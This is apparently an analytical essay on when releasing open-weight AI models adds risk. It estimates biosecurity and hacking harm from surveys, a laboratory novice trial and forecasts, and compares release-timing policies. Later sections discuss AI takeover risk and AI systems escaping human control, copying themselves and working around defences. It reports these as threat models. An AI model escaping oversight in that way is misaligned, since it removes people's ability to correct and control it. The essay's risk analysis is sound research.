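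In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if safeguards were also in place. The safeguards were mandatory screening of customers and orders by companies that sell synthetic DNA, and a requirement to keep the most advanced models closed and protect them against attempts to bypass their refusals.

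This part of the survey is the most relevant to open weights, but it combines the effect of keeping weights closed with the effect of screening. Together they reduce the risk by 0.85 points a year, or about 0.07 a month. If each measure helps, keeping models closed accounts for no more than that. An open release would add less risk in a world that already screens DNA orders well, but the published medians don't show how much less.

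### What the laboratory trial adds

These experts had to guess how much AI helps a novice in a real laboratory, but Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model the making of a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests, so the trial is more relevant to open models than a test of an ordinary closed service would be.

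The main outcome was completing the three core tasks within eight weeks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, though people with language models tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that language models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

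So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On the main outcome, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with language models to the rate without them extends to 2.62. If the true rate without them is 6.6%, the rate with them could be as high as 17%. That would be an increase of more than 10 percentage points, the increase Righetti assumes in his scenario, although for a harder task. The trial therefore makes his scenario look less likely for mid-2025 models but doesn't rule it out.

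Tests done on a computer can give very different results from laboratory studies. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. An assessor who assumed that this threefold improvement meant three times as many people could make a virus would have been badly wrong about the laboratory result.

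The trial helps estimate only one of Righetti's factors, the share of people who could do the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, so they did not test whether novices could obtain them, and they could not measure how many people would want to cause an epidemic. They also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because people are getting better at using language models and developers are building tools around them.

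The models in the trial are now more than a year old, but their age matters less for open-weight models than for the best closed ones. Participants could use GPT-5 for the last two weeks, and CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from April 2026, had about the same general capability as GPT-5. If the two are also about equally capable in biology, which nobody has shown, the trial gives some evidence about the open models of spring 2026 but very little about those of 2027.

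Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, connect the trial to the chance of an outbreak. They surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before the results came out, and 65 of them again afterwards. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the people with language models to complete the core tasks, five times the actual share. Yet after learning the result, the group lowered its median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 only from 0.3% to 0.2%. That estimate includes accidental laboratory releases, which an open model might hardly affect.

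The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of people succeed with language models and 5% without. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an outbreak was 0.7% in that case, compared with 0.3% if only 5% succeed with language models. A fivefold improvement in laboratory skill roughly doubles the risk, presumably because skill is only one of the obstacles. If an outbreak kills 2.5 million people on average, the increase of 0.4 percentage points a year would add roughly 800 expected deaths a month.

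### Why rare disasters dominate the average

Greenblatt's figure of 8,300 deaths a month is a long-run average. If it comes from a 0.33% annual chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people, such a pandemic would begin in about one month out of 3,600, and the other months would have no deaths from this cause. If he is right, there is a 97% chance of ten years without such a pandemic, so a year without one after a release is almost no evidence that the estimate was too high.

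The average also depends heavily on the worst pandemics. Righetti compared several ways of estimating how many people an epidemic kills. Most gave an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, but leaving out epidemics that killed more than 100 million people reduced this to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Epidemics that large, which most people will never see, therefore account for more than half of the expected deaths.

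Extinction is the extreme case. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses two estimates of the annual risk that a genetically engineered pathogen kills everyone: 0.0002%, in line with superforecasters' views, and 0.0228%, in line with domain experts' views. With a world population of 8 billion, the lower estimate means 16,000 expected deaths a year and the higher one 1.8 million. Open models would be responsible for only part of this risk, but even such a small difference between probability estimates can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

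Medians hide this problem. Righetti's 14,000 deaths a year is the middle result of his simulations, whose 90% range runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Expected harm is an average over all the possibilities, and the average of such a lopsided distribution lies far above its middle. If the results are roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, the average is

median × e^(σ²/2), where σ = ln(305,000 / 1,200) / 3.29 ≈ 1.68.

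This gives about 58,000 deaths a year. The same calculation raises his baseline from 2,000 to about 8,000. The increase is about 50,000 deaths a year, or 4,000 a month, which is four times the difference between the medians and half of Greenblatt's estimate. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two comes from comparing a median with an average.

The median of a group's forecasts has the same drawback. Before the trial, a quarter of Parry and colleagues' respondents put the chance of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. The median of 0.3% would be the same if everyone in the top quarter had answered 20%. The mean would reflect those higher answers, but it also lets one careless forecaster determine the result. It is best to calculate both and, if they differ greatly, to find out why the forecasters with the highest answers are so worried.

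### A monthly figure for hacking

Criminals attack computer networks every day, and most attacks harm one organisation at a time, so the losses are more frequent than those from biological attacks and less concentrated in rare disasters. A monthly figure is therefore easier to estimate, because the assessor can start from past losses and ask how much a new capability would increase them.

Police forces collect reports from victims, insurers hold records of claims, and researchers can trace ransom payments made in cryptocurrency. Each source gives a different total. Many victims never go to the police, insured companies are not typical of all companies, and ransom payments leave out the cost of repairs and lost business. The assessor should pick the source that best matches the threat and avoid adding together totals that include the same attacks.

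Righetti's method of multiplying factors works here too. For a specific type of attack,

monthly risk = B × s × u × v,

where B is the current monthly loss, s is the share of that loss caused by attackers whom a lack of skill or labour holds back, u is the proportional increase in their successful attacks, and v is the size of an added attack relative to an existing one. The share s matters because some criminals already have all the access they can use. What limits them is the difficulty of collecting ransoms or laundering money, and a better model may not help much with either.

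The figures in this example are invented. Suppose current losses are $1 billion a month.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share from attackers short of skill or labour (s) | 10% | 24% | 60% |
| Increase in their successful attacks (u) | 10% | 45% | 200% |
| Relative size of an added attack (v) | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |

Multiplying the middle values gives about $77 million a month. Multiplying all the low values gives $5 million and multiplying all the high values gives $1.2 billion, but the factors are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If the factors are independent and lognormal, and each low-to-high range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the 90% range for the result is about $13 million to $460 million. The average is about $140 million, again well above the middle estimate.

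The increase in successful attacks is the hardest factor to estimate. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts on a simulated network, but that doesn't show how many more companies would lose money, because an attacker still has to get into a real, defended network and profit from it. As in biology, a test on a computer is a poor substitute for evidence of what people achieve with the model.

Hacking can also cause rare disasters. An attack on an electricity grid, or on software that thousands of companies use, could cost more than years of ordinary crime. The assessor should estimate the risk of such disasters separately, because they may hardly appear in recent loss data. As an invented example, a 0.1% monthly chance of a $50 billion loss would add $50 million a month to the expected loss, about two-thirds as much as the middle estimate for ordinary attacks.

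Because losses are frequent, the assessor can check the estimate after a release, which is nearly impossible for pandemics. Even so, an extra $77 million on top of $1 billion is an increase of about 8%, which normal monthly variation could easily hide. It helps to look for changes in the attacks that the model makes easier, such as those on a certain kind of software, rather than in total losses.

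### Reporting a range

The biological estimates look fairly close together after conversion. The table uses 2.5 million deaths per epidemic wherever a source gives only a probability.

| Source | Comparison | Added deaths a month |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's reviewers | AI help against none, medians | 500 |
| Parry and colleagues | Fivefold improvement in laboratory skill against none | About 800 |
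| Righetti | AI help against none, medians | 1,000 |
| Williams and colleagues | AI matches top virologists against 2028 baseline | 2,500 |
| Greenblatt | Open models against well-guarded closed ones, at 0.1% a year | 2,500 |
| Righetti | AI help against none, approximate averages | About 4,000 |
| Greenblatt | Open models against well-guarded closed ones, headline figure | 8,300 |

This agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the estimates are not fully independent. Righetti worked on the 2025 survey and the laboratory trial as well as his own model, and his reviewers had read his reasoning. Also, only Greenblatt's estimates isolate the effect of open weights. The others compare different levels of AI capability, so they apply to an open release only if closed models would otherwise have kept the capability from the people in question.

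Righetti's 90% range for his scenario, converted to a monthly figure, runs from 100 to about 25,000 deaths. This range includes the small baseline risk, but it reflects the uncertainty better than the spread of central estimates does. An assessor without better evidence could use it together with an average of a few thousand deaths. A single figure such as 8,300 is more precise than anyone can justify, and it hides the assumptions about attackers and pandemic size that people disagree about.

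All these figures assume that the model has the capability. In 2025, Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that o3, used well, could give amateurs significant help. At that probability, his 8,300 deaths a month fall to about 2,900. Participants in the laboratory trial could use o3, and their results are a reason to lower the probability for that model.

For a model that certainly has the capability, a four-month advance at a constant monthly risk would cause between 400 and 100,000 expected deaths. Most of that uncertainty comes from the monthly risk. An assessor will usually learn more by investigating how many people would attempt an attack than by refining the estimate of N by a few weeks, unless there is a real chance that no rival would publish for years.

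## Checking for effects that are more than a change of date

Adding up the monthly risk from R to N gives the right answer only if the release is a pure time shift. To check this, the assessor can picture the world a year or more after N and ask whether it would be any different if the developer had not published. By then an open model with the capability exists either way. If something else differs, the calculation needs a second part:

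added harm = (extra harm from R to N) + ∫ [r₁(t) − r₀(t)] dt, from t = N onwards,

where r₁ and r₀ are the expected monthly harm with and without the release.

The second part can easily be larger than the first, because it builds up over years. With the invented figures used earlier, a four-month advance at 1,000 units a month adds 4,000 units of harm. If the release also left the monthly risk 5% higher for ten years after N, that increase would add another 6,000.

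Some differences, such as the extra practice attackers get from an early release, fade on their own. For the others, it helps to ask whether the model that would have arrived at N would have had the same effect. Often it would, so the early release changes only the date of the effect.

### Moving a curve and changing its shape

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord draws a similar distinction on a much larger scale. He represents the future as a curve whose height is how well humanity is doing at each moment, so the area under it is the total value of the future. An advancement moves the whole curve earlier by a fixed amount. A speed-up compresses the curve, so events happen increasingly far ahead of their original schedule. A gain raises the curve, and a loss lowers it.

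Ord warns that people often mistake one kind of change for another. For example, they may think a scientific discovery improves every later year, when the improvement lasts only until someone else would have made it. The discovery may still count as an advancement if it lets people reach later stages of development sooner. Likewise, if an open release only makes one capability available sooner, the two curves meet again at N, but they never meet again if it also brings forward everything that comes afterwards.

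His approximation for the value of an advancement works for harm too. Suppose the monthly harm from open models would rise from 1,000 units today to 5,000 in ten years as the models improve. If a release moves that whole curve one month earlier, the harm over the ten years rises by about

(5,000 − 1,000) × 1 month = 4,000 units.

Each month's harm moves into the month before, so the months in between cancel out. The net effect is one more month at the final level and one fewer at today's level. In this example, moving everything one month earlier does as much harm as moving a single capability four months earlier.

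The result depends on whether the end of the dangerous period also moves. If the danger will end when some defence arrives, and that defence also comes a month sooner, there is no extra month at the end, and total harm falls by about 1,000 units. But an open release may not bring defences forward, a limitation that also applied to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument. It may give model builders a new method without leading any government to pass a DNA screening law sooner. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) uses the term "differential progress" for advancing some kinds of progress relative to others, and treats it as a separate kind of intervention.

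### Methods that speed up later models

A release can most clearly bring later capabilities forward by revealing how the developer built the model. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, Greenblatt argues against a release that reveals substantial advances the other main developers don't already have. Anyone who downloads the weights can study the model's architecture, and may be able to infer something about its training data from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Greenblatt doesn't find this concern very decisive, since most AI companies leak ideas anyway, but thinks it could matter in some cases.

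Correcting N for what a rival learned from the release isn't enough, because copied methods also bring forward capabilities that no model has yet.

The best reply is that other developers would have found the method themselves. If a method brings all later open models forward by two months, but another company would have published it a year later, the two-month lead should gradually disappear after that year. Ord represents this effect with a curve that decays over time. The assessor then needs to estimate how long the method would have stayed secret. Cottier estimated six months for the ideas behind GPT-3, though with a wide range. A developer can also reveal less of the method by publishing the weights without describing the training in detail.

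Small advances add up when each release helps the next. Suppose twelve developers publish in turn, and each release brings every later model forward by one month. Without these releases, a particular dangerous capability would have become widely available in January 2032. The first release moves that date to December 2031, and the twelfth moves it to January 2031. Each assessor takes the earlier releases as given and correctly reports an advance of one month, or 1,000 units of harm, yet together the twelve releases advance the capability by a year and add 12,000 units. This is the problem of the rising baseline again, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls "risk creep". The Forum also notes that a baseline fixed at some past date could handicap a developer whose competitors are less careful. A sensible assessment would report both the one-month advance and a running total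 for the series.

### The model that would have come instead

Two models with the same general capabilities can differ in how much they help someone do harm, for example if only one developer removed virology papers from the training data. Greenblatt guesses that this kind of filtering could lower the risk of bioterrorism by a factor of two or three. He doesn't expect it to eliminate the risk, because a would-be terrorist could train the model on the missing material. That takes some effort, though, and may work less well than including the material from the start.

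In the table below, an unfiltered model carries a risk of 1,000 units a month and a filtered one 400. The developer publishes in month 2, and a rival has a comparable model ready for month 6. The two worlds are the same after month 18.

| Published in month 2 | What the rival does | Added harm |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | Publishes an unfiltered model in month 6 in either case | 1,600 |
| Filtered model | Would have published an unfiltered model in month 6, but now waits until month 18 | −5,600 |
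| Unfiltered model | Publishes a filtered model in month 6, and nobody publishes an unfiltered one until month 18 | 11,200 |

In the second row the release prevents harm, because people spend a year with the safer model when they would otherwise have had the more dangerous one. A developer claiming this benefit needs evidence that the rival would hold back its own model. A good filtered model might deter some companies from publishing, but it would not stop one that is determined to. The benefit also disappears once somebody trains the filtered-out knowledge back into the model and shares the result.

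The release in the third row looks like a four-month advance but does almost three times as much damage as four months at 1,000 units. Defining the capability precisely will catch many of these cases by correcting N. If the capability is "substantial help with virology", for example, the rival's filtered model may not have it, in which case N is month 18. A precise definition won't catch cases like the third row, where the filtered model has the capability in a weaker form and the risk from it is lower but not zero.

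An unguarded release can also affect the safeguards on other companies' models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the thirteen AI safety frameworks published by October 2025. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, let it relax its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it promised to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

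Williams, Dreksler and colleagues point out that when an unguarded model is already available, relaxing the safeguards on another model does no harm only if bad actors know about the unguarded one, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Switching from a closed model to an open one may be particularly hard, because the user has to arrange the computing power.

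If the model arriving at N would have been just as unguarded, it would have given other companies the same reason to relax their safeguards, so the release only changes when they do so. If that model would have been better guarded, the weaker safeguards that result from the release are a lasting harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies count their competitors' expected systems in the baseline, as this comparison does, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. For example, a developer that skips filtering because it expects a rival to skip it too may give that rival the same reason to do so.

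### Harm that outlasts the early months

Deaths between R and N are permanent, but the sum from R to N already counts them. The after-N test concerns further harm that follows from them. For example, Greenblatt fears that an early attack would be imitated, and he compares this to mass shootings in the United States. A commenter on his post suggested that COVID-19 had made society "dumber and more reactive", and that a surge in bioterrorism could similarly impair decisions at a critical time.

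Whether imitation is more than a time shift depends on how it works. If every attack sets off a wave of imitators that eventually dies down, the assessor can add the expected harm from that wave to the monthly risk. For example, if the monthly chance of an attack is 1% and an attack leads to 200 units of imitation harm a month for five years, imitation adds 120 units to the monthly risk (0.01 × 200 × 60), or 480 units over a four-month advance. The estimate should include all of that harm, even though most of it comes after N.

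Releasing a model earlier can do lasting harm if a single famous attack is enough to inspire imitators indefinitely. If that attack would have happened eventually, the release only starts the more dangerous period earlier. But if it would otherwise never have happened, perhaps because defenders would have closed the opening a few months after N, a short advance can produce imitators for decades. An early attack may also prompt governments to act, as Scott Alexander expects, which would lower the later risk. Nobody has good evidence on which effect is larger, so an assessor should probably show the estimate with and without imitation.

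### Safety research and public awareness

A release can also leave the world better off after N. Greenblatt thinks the benefit of a lower risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and seize power, probably outweighs the deaths he expects. He puts the chance of takeover at roughly 30%, and the expected share of people killed by takeover and other causes at perhaps 20%.

He thinks open models reduce this risk in two ways. Safety researchers outside the AI companies can retrain the models however they like, study versions that never refuse, and look at the calculations inside them. Open models also make the public and governments more aware of what AI can do, which he thinks helps against other dangers too, such as a small group using AI to carry out a coup.

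Greenblatt doesn't calculate how large the benefit has to be, but it can be calculated from his figures. If 20% of 8 billion people die, that is 1.6 billion deaths. To offset 100,000 deaths, a year of open access has to reduce that number by only one part in 16,000. A four-month advance brings a third of the deaths and a third of the extra research time, so the required effect per month of access is the same.

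A threshold this small is easy to pass, but if open models instead made takeover more likely by even one part in 16,000, they would double the expected deaths. Greenblatt lists one way they could raise the risk, by helping outside researchers build more capable AI. He also mentions, more speculatively, that they might slow AI down by taking revenue from the largest companies. The conclusion rests on his judgement about which effects are larger, and he says he hasn't fully justified that judgement. He would not campaign for such releases, which he describes as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He thinks open weights would have much less benefit if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

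One commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's large R1 and V3 models and had mostly worked with small ones, such as an 8-billion-parameter version of R1 and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ. If so, developers could publish small models and keep large ones closed, and researchers would lose little. Small models will also become dangerous somewhat later, and developers would lose fewer customers by filtering biology data from their training, because people rarely choose a small model for its knowledge of virology. Others replied that researchers do use a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and will probably move to larger ones. The objection seems strong for 2025, when the exchange took place, but it is a weaker answer to the argument about public awareness, since people can notice what a large model does without studying its weights, although they might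 learn the same thing from a closed service.

Greenblatt reverses his view at higher levels of capability. He thinks open weights will probably be bad once models can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. He also expects the biological risk to be much higher once models can speed up the development of new weapons, not just help amateurs with known ones. He wrote this in June 2025, so an assessor has to test whether a current model is still below those levels.

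Speeding up AI research earlier can permanently bring forward later advances. Suppose an open model makes the whole field's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, and a rival would have published an equivalent four months later. By then, the field has made six months' worth of progress at the old pace instead of four. After that, it moves at the faster pace with or without the open release, so the two-month lead makes every later advance in algorithms arrive 2 / 1.5, or about 1.3, calendar months sooner.

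### AI systems that escape human control

Toner limits her case for adaptation to misuse. She sees the adaptation buffer as a version of how people have usually coped when technology gave bad actors more powerful tools, but nobody has experience coping with machines that are smarter and more capable than humans. Her case also excludes policies aimed at the most capable systems of the day, such as export controls on the chips needed to train them.

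This limit matters for the after-N test. A criminal's hacking tool becomes less dangerous as companies fix their software, and it doesn't adapt to the fixes. An escaped system, however, might copy itself, improve and work around each new defence. If that happened between R and N, the two worlds would still differ after an equivalent model arrived at N.

The number of models matters too. After N, the world with the release may have two comparable open models, while the world without it has one. For misuse, the second model adds little if the first can already do what the misuser needs. But Williams, Dreksler and colleagues observe that if one model carries a 1% chance of a loss of control, two such models could double it, and escaped systems might exchange code or make each other's behaviour worse. The best reply is that the danger may depend on how many copies people run and how carefully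 they run them. If so, a second model adds less risk when it only divides the same users.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, makes a more general argument that open models won't matter much for this risk. He expects that when somebody publishes an open equivalent of a dangerous closed model, perhaps a year later, far stronger closed systems will be able to find and stop anyone who misuses it. The February 2026 post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* quotes him and replies that this would require worldwide surveillance of open-model users, that no country could set this up alone in time, and that closed models aren't far enough ahead.

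Kokotajlo's argument also depends on the open model being well behind the strongest systems. It gives little reassurance if a developer publishes its best model as soon as it is ready, because no stronger system would yet exist to contain that model.

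## Choosing when to release

A developer with rough figures for the monthly risk and benefit can work out when publishing a model starts to do more good than harm. The calculation is short if release only makes the same capabilities available earlier. Learning the monthly risk before an irreversible release is harder, as is making sure that the risk falls while the developer waits.

### The delay rule

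Suppose a developer can publish on any date R up to N. The public then has the capability from R instead of from N, and the net gain is

net gain = ∫ [b(t) − r(t)] dt, from t = R to t = N,

where b(t) is the monthly benefit and r(t) the monthly risk. Holding the weights for one more month avoids that month's risk and gives up that month's benefit. The developer should therefore hold while the risk exceeds the benefit, and publish once the benefit is larger and likely to stay larger. After N, people have the capability anyway, so holding the weights avoids no further risk.

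The amounts in this section's examples are again invented. If the monthly risk is 1,000 units now and halves every 12 months, while the benefit stays at 600, the risk falls to the level of the benefit after

12 × log₂(1,000 / 600) ≈ 8.8 months.

If no rival publishes first, the best release date is 8.8 months away. If a rival publishes in month 4, waiting until then prevents about 3,570 units of harm and forgoes 2,400 units of benefit, a net gain of about 1,170. Waiting another 4.8 months would avoid no further risk, and people would go without whatever the developer's model does better than the rival's.

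The table compares several release dates with holding until the rival publishes.

| Release date | Net gain if a rival publishes in month 4 | Net gain if a rival publishes in month 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | −1,170 | 140 |
| Month 6 | 0 | 1,610 |
| Month 8.8 | 0 | 1,760 |
| Month 12 | 0 | 1,600 |
| After the rival | 0 | 0 |

If a rival releases in month 20, publishing about three months before or after the best date loses only about 150 units, because risk and benefit are nearly equal around that date. The developer therefore doesn't have to find the exact month. But publishing immediately loses almost all of the possible gain, and waiting for the rival loses all of it.

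In this example, the developer doesn't need to forecast N either. Each month, it can check whether anyone else has published and whether the risk still exceeds the benefit. The chance that a rival is about to publish affects how much another month of holding is likely to save, but not whether holding is better than publishing.

A forecast of N does matter if the risk could later rise above the benefit, because the developer can't take the weights back. Suppose the benefit is 600 units a month, and the risk is 300 a month for the first six months, then rises to 1,000 because cheaper hardware lets more people run the model. Releasing now gains 1,800 units if a rival would otherwise publish in month 6, but loses 5,400 if nobody else would publish until month 24. Releasing now is worthwhile only if N is less than 10.5 months.

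The 8.8-month answer also assumes that defences improve during the wait. If defenders only start work once the capability is widely available, withholding the weights delays the danger without reducing it.

### A short advance can still do harm

If a release only brings risk and benefit forward, and both are steady, the net gain is simply

(b − r) × (N − R).

The number of months by which a release advances a capability determines the size of the net benefit or harm, but not which of the two it is. If each month brings 600 units of benefit and 1,000 of risk, a four-month advance loses 1,600 units and a twelve-month advance loses 4,800. If the two rates are reversed, the same advances gain 1,600 and 4,800. So a developer who defends a release because a rival is only four months away has shown that any harm is limited, but not that the benefit is greater than the harm. Someone who opposes a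 release because it brings a capability forward by a year has shown only that a lot is at stake.

Whether a hold is worthwhile can still depend on the number of months. If arranging one costs 2,000 units however long it lasts, perhaps because a government has to set up a licensing system, then the hold is worthwhile if it prevents a loss of 4,800 units but not if it prevents a loss of 1,600.

When the rates change over time, the length of the advance can also affect whether early release does net good or harm. In the table, publishing at once does harm if the rival is four months away and slight good if the rival is twenty months away, because the later months bring more benefit than risk. Even with the rival twenty months away, waiting until month 8.8 does much better than publishing at once.

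### Waiting to learn more

Developers rarely know the monthly risk when they have to decide whether to release. Suppose it is equally likely to be 100 or 1,000 units, the monthly benefit is 600 units, and a rival will publish in 12 months. The average risk is 550 units a month, so publishing now has an expected gain of 50 units a month, or 600 in total.

Suppose that two months of testing would reveal the true risk. If it is low, the developer publishes and the public gains 500 units a month for the remaining ten months. If it is high, the developer waits until the rival publishes, and the public neither gains nor loses. The expected gain is half of 5,000, or 2,500, more than four times the expected gain from publishing now. Waiting gives up two months of expected gain, or 100 units, and removes a 50% chance of a 4,000-unit loss.

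Waiting has this advantage because publication is irreversible. If the developer could withdraw the weights, it could publish now, run the tests, and withdraw them if the risk proved high. The expected gain would be 2,600, slightly better than waiting. A hosted service allows nearly the same approach, although people who know the developer is watching may not behave as they would with their own copy.

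*Real Option AI* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the timing of AI companies' releases. In its model, companies make small, easily reversed updates often and hard-to-reverse changes rarely.

Imperfect tests can still justify waiting. If they miss half of the dangerous models, waiting still has an expected gain of 1,500. But the results must be able to change the decision, because a developer who would publish regardless gains nothing from two months of testing. The rival also has to be far enough away for the results to matter. In this example, waiting is better only if N is more than two and a half months off.

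There is always something more to learn, so a developer can use this argument to put off a release forever. The developer can avoid this by writing down in advance which result would change its mind and when it expects to have that result.

Commey treats irreversibility differently, as a one-time loss from publishing the weights. This loss covers harm from the weights staying in circulation that the ongoing risk does not include, and it applies even if the developer has nothing left to learn. The value of waiting, by contrast, is the chance to avoid a mistake. An assessor who uses both should take care not to count the same harm twice.

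### The developer's benefit and the public's

So far we have counted the benefit to everyone, but a developer's own incentives can lead to a very different date. Commey describes a developer as maximising its profit minus its share of the harm. If publishing earns the developer 150 units a month and it bears 10% of the harm, its share of the risk starts at 100, less than it earns, so it would publish immediately, although the best date for the public is still 8.8 months away.

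A developer can also wait too long to publish. If it would lose 50 units a month in subscriptions by publishing, it would never publish, even after month 8.8, when the public would gain. Commey notes that closed access protects subscription revenue, usage data and control over other companies' products, which are valuable to the developer whether or not the delay makes anyone safer. Open releases can also benefit the developer by attracting users, undercutting a competitor's product or establishing a technical standard, while other people bear the harm from misuse.

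Making developers pay for all of the harm would not fix the timing by itself. The first developer would then pay the full cost of misuse but receive only a quarter of the benefit, so it would wait almost 33 months, until the monthly risk fell to 150. In this example it would choose the right date if it bore 25% of the harm, matching its share of the benefit. A government that introduces liability for open releases therefore also has to consider who receives the benefits.

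### What a deadline does to defenders

People who find flaws in software have long faced a similar choice. They usually tell the software's maker before the public, so that the company has time to release a patch. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) studies how long this protected period should be, and points out that its length affects both the speed and the quality of the patch. The company pays for the patch while its customers suffer many of the losses from attacks, so without a deadline it may work too slowly. If the deadline is too short, attackers learn of the flaw before customers can protect themselves.

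*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) summarises a model by Arora and colleagues in which the best deadline is long enough for the company to finish the patch but short enough to make the company start work. The software industry settled on 90 days, with a possible extension of 30.

An announced release date could similarly make defenders work faster before an open release. Suppose a closed model has just shown the capability, and defenders need 18 months of full-time work to end the danger. Until the weights come out, they work at a quarter of their full pace if no release date has been announced, and at three-quarters if one has.

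| Release | Work done before release | Exposure after release |
|---|---|---|
| Month 12, unannounced | 3 months | 15 months |
| Month 12, announced at the start | 9 months | 9 months |
| Month 8, announced at the start | 6 months | 12 months |

The announced release in month 8 comes four months earlier than the unannounced one but leaves people exposed for three fewer months, so a longer delay is not always safer if nobody knows when it will end.

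The comparison has limits. A software flaw usually has one company responsible for it, and one patch can fix it, whereas a hacking model threatens thousands of organisations, many of which may never hear about the deadline or can't afford to act on it. If a hospital misses the date, its patients suffer. The deadline also has to be believable, and a developer that has postponed a release twice will struggle to persuade anyone that the third date is real.

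Landolt and colleagues add that AI is weakening the conditions that made software disclosure work. A protected period helps when attackers don't yet know about the flaw, the company can patch it before they find it, and working backwards from the patch to an attack takes long enough for users to install the patch. AI agents can now find the same flaws independently, and working backwards from a patch to an attack now takes hours instead of days or weeks.

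### Giving defenders the model first

One response is to give defenders a stronger model before everyone else gets it. Landolt and colleagues represent this as a game in which a laboratory chooses how many weeks defenders have the new model to themselves, and then a defender and an attacker race to patch or exploit the same flaws. The defender has more steps to complete, because it has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, whereas the attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working exploit.

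When the attacker and defender get each new model at the same time, the frequency of attacks in the game rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while the defender's overall losses hardly change. Giving the defender Mythos Preview first brings the frequency back down to 0.27. The best head start is 24 weeks if there are two flaws to patch and 12 weeks if there is only one.

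The 168-day figure should not guide a real decision. Landolt and colleagues estimated the models' abilities by having GPT-5.1 play five security experts. They also chose the cost of delay from the range in which an intermediate head start is best. Most importantly for open releases, the attacker in their game stays one model behind until the laboratory publishes, so no rival can end the head start early.

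Commey's model does include that possibility. If defenders take an average of 1/μ years to put protection in place, attackers take an average of 1/λ years to find a substitute for the model, and defenders have exclusive access for τ years, the chance that a representative defender is protected in time is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The formula assumes that both times are random, with the same chance of finishing each month. The table applies it to attackers who need six months on average.

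| Average time defenders need | Length of exclusive access | Chance of protection in time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 52% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 63% |
| 3 months | 12 months | 67% |
| 6 weeks | 3 months | 73% |

Making exclusive access four times as long helps less than making defenders twice as fast. In the first three rows, the defender's chance of finishing in time cannot exceed two-thirds however long exclusive access lasts, because some attackers will find a substitute first. In Commey's own example, defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, so a year of exclusive access gives defenders only an 11% chance.

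### What starts the clock

Release policies differ in what has to happen before the developer publishes a model. Commey calls OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 the canonical example of using time as a policy tool. People could study the smaller versions before the largest one came out, but the passage of time is not evidence that a model is safe. Smaller versions may also lack the ability that makes the largest one dangerous.

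A developer can instead wait until someone else has published an equivalent model. This policy never brings a capability forward, provided the other model really is equivalent for the people likely to misuse it. It also prevents two developers from each using the other's plans to justify a release, because only published weights count. However, if every developer followed the policy, nobody would publish first. The public also gets no early benefit, even when that benefit would exceed the risk. If a rival publishes in month 20, the whole 1,760 units are lost.

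Thinking Machines proposes basing the timing of release on evidence. At each stage, the developer chooses the most open form of access that the evidence supports, such as a monitored service, customisation on the developer's own machines, or access for vetted defenders. The developer uses what it learns at one stage to guide the next, and a model too risky to publish today may become safe to publish as defences improve. The company acknowledges that defenders learn by working with capable models, but that every expansion of access also reaches more people who might misuse them. It adds that the stages must move quickly enough for the lessons to remain relevant.

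This comes closest to the delay rule, because the developer publishes when the risk has fallen far enough, regardless of the date or its rivals' actions. But it gives defenders no date to work towards, and the developer judges evidence about its own product. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, also want openness to depend on demonstrated safety. They warn that, without common standards, one company can do minimal evaluation and publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

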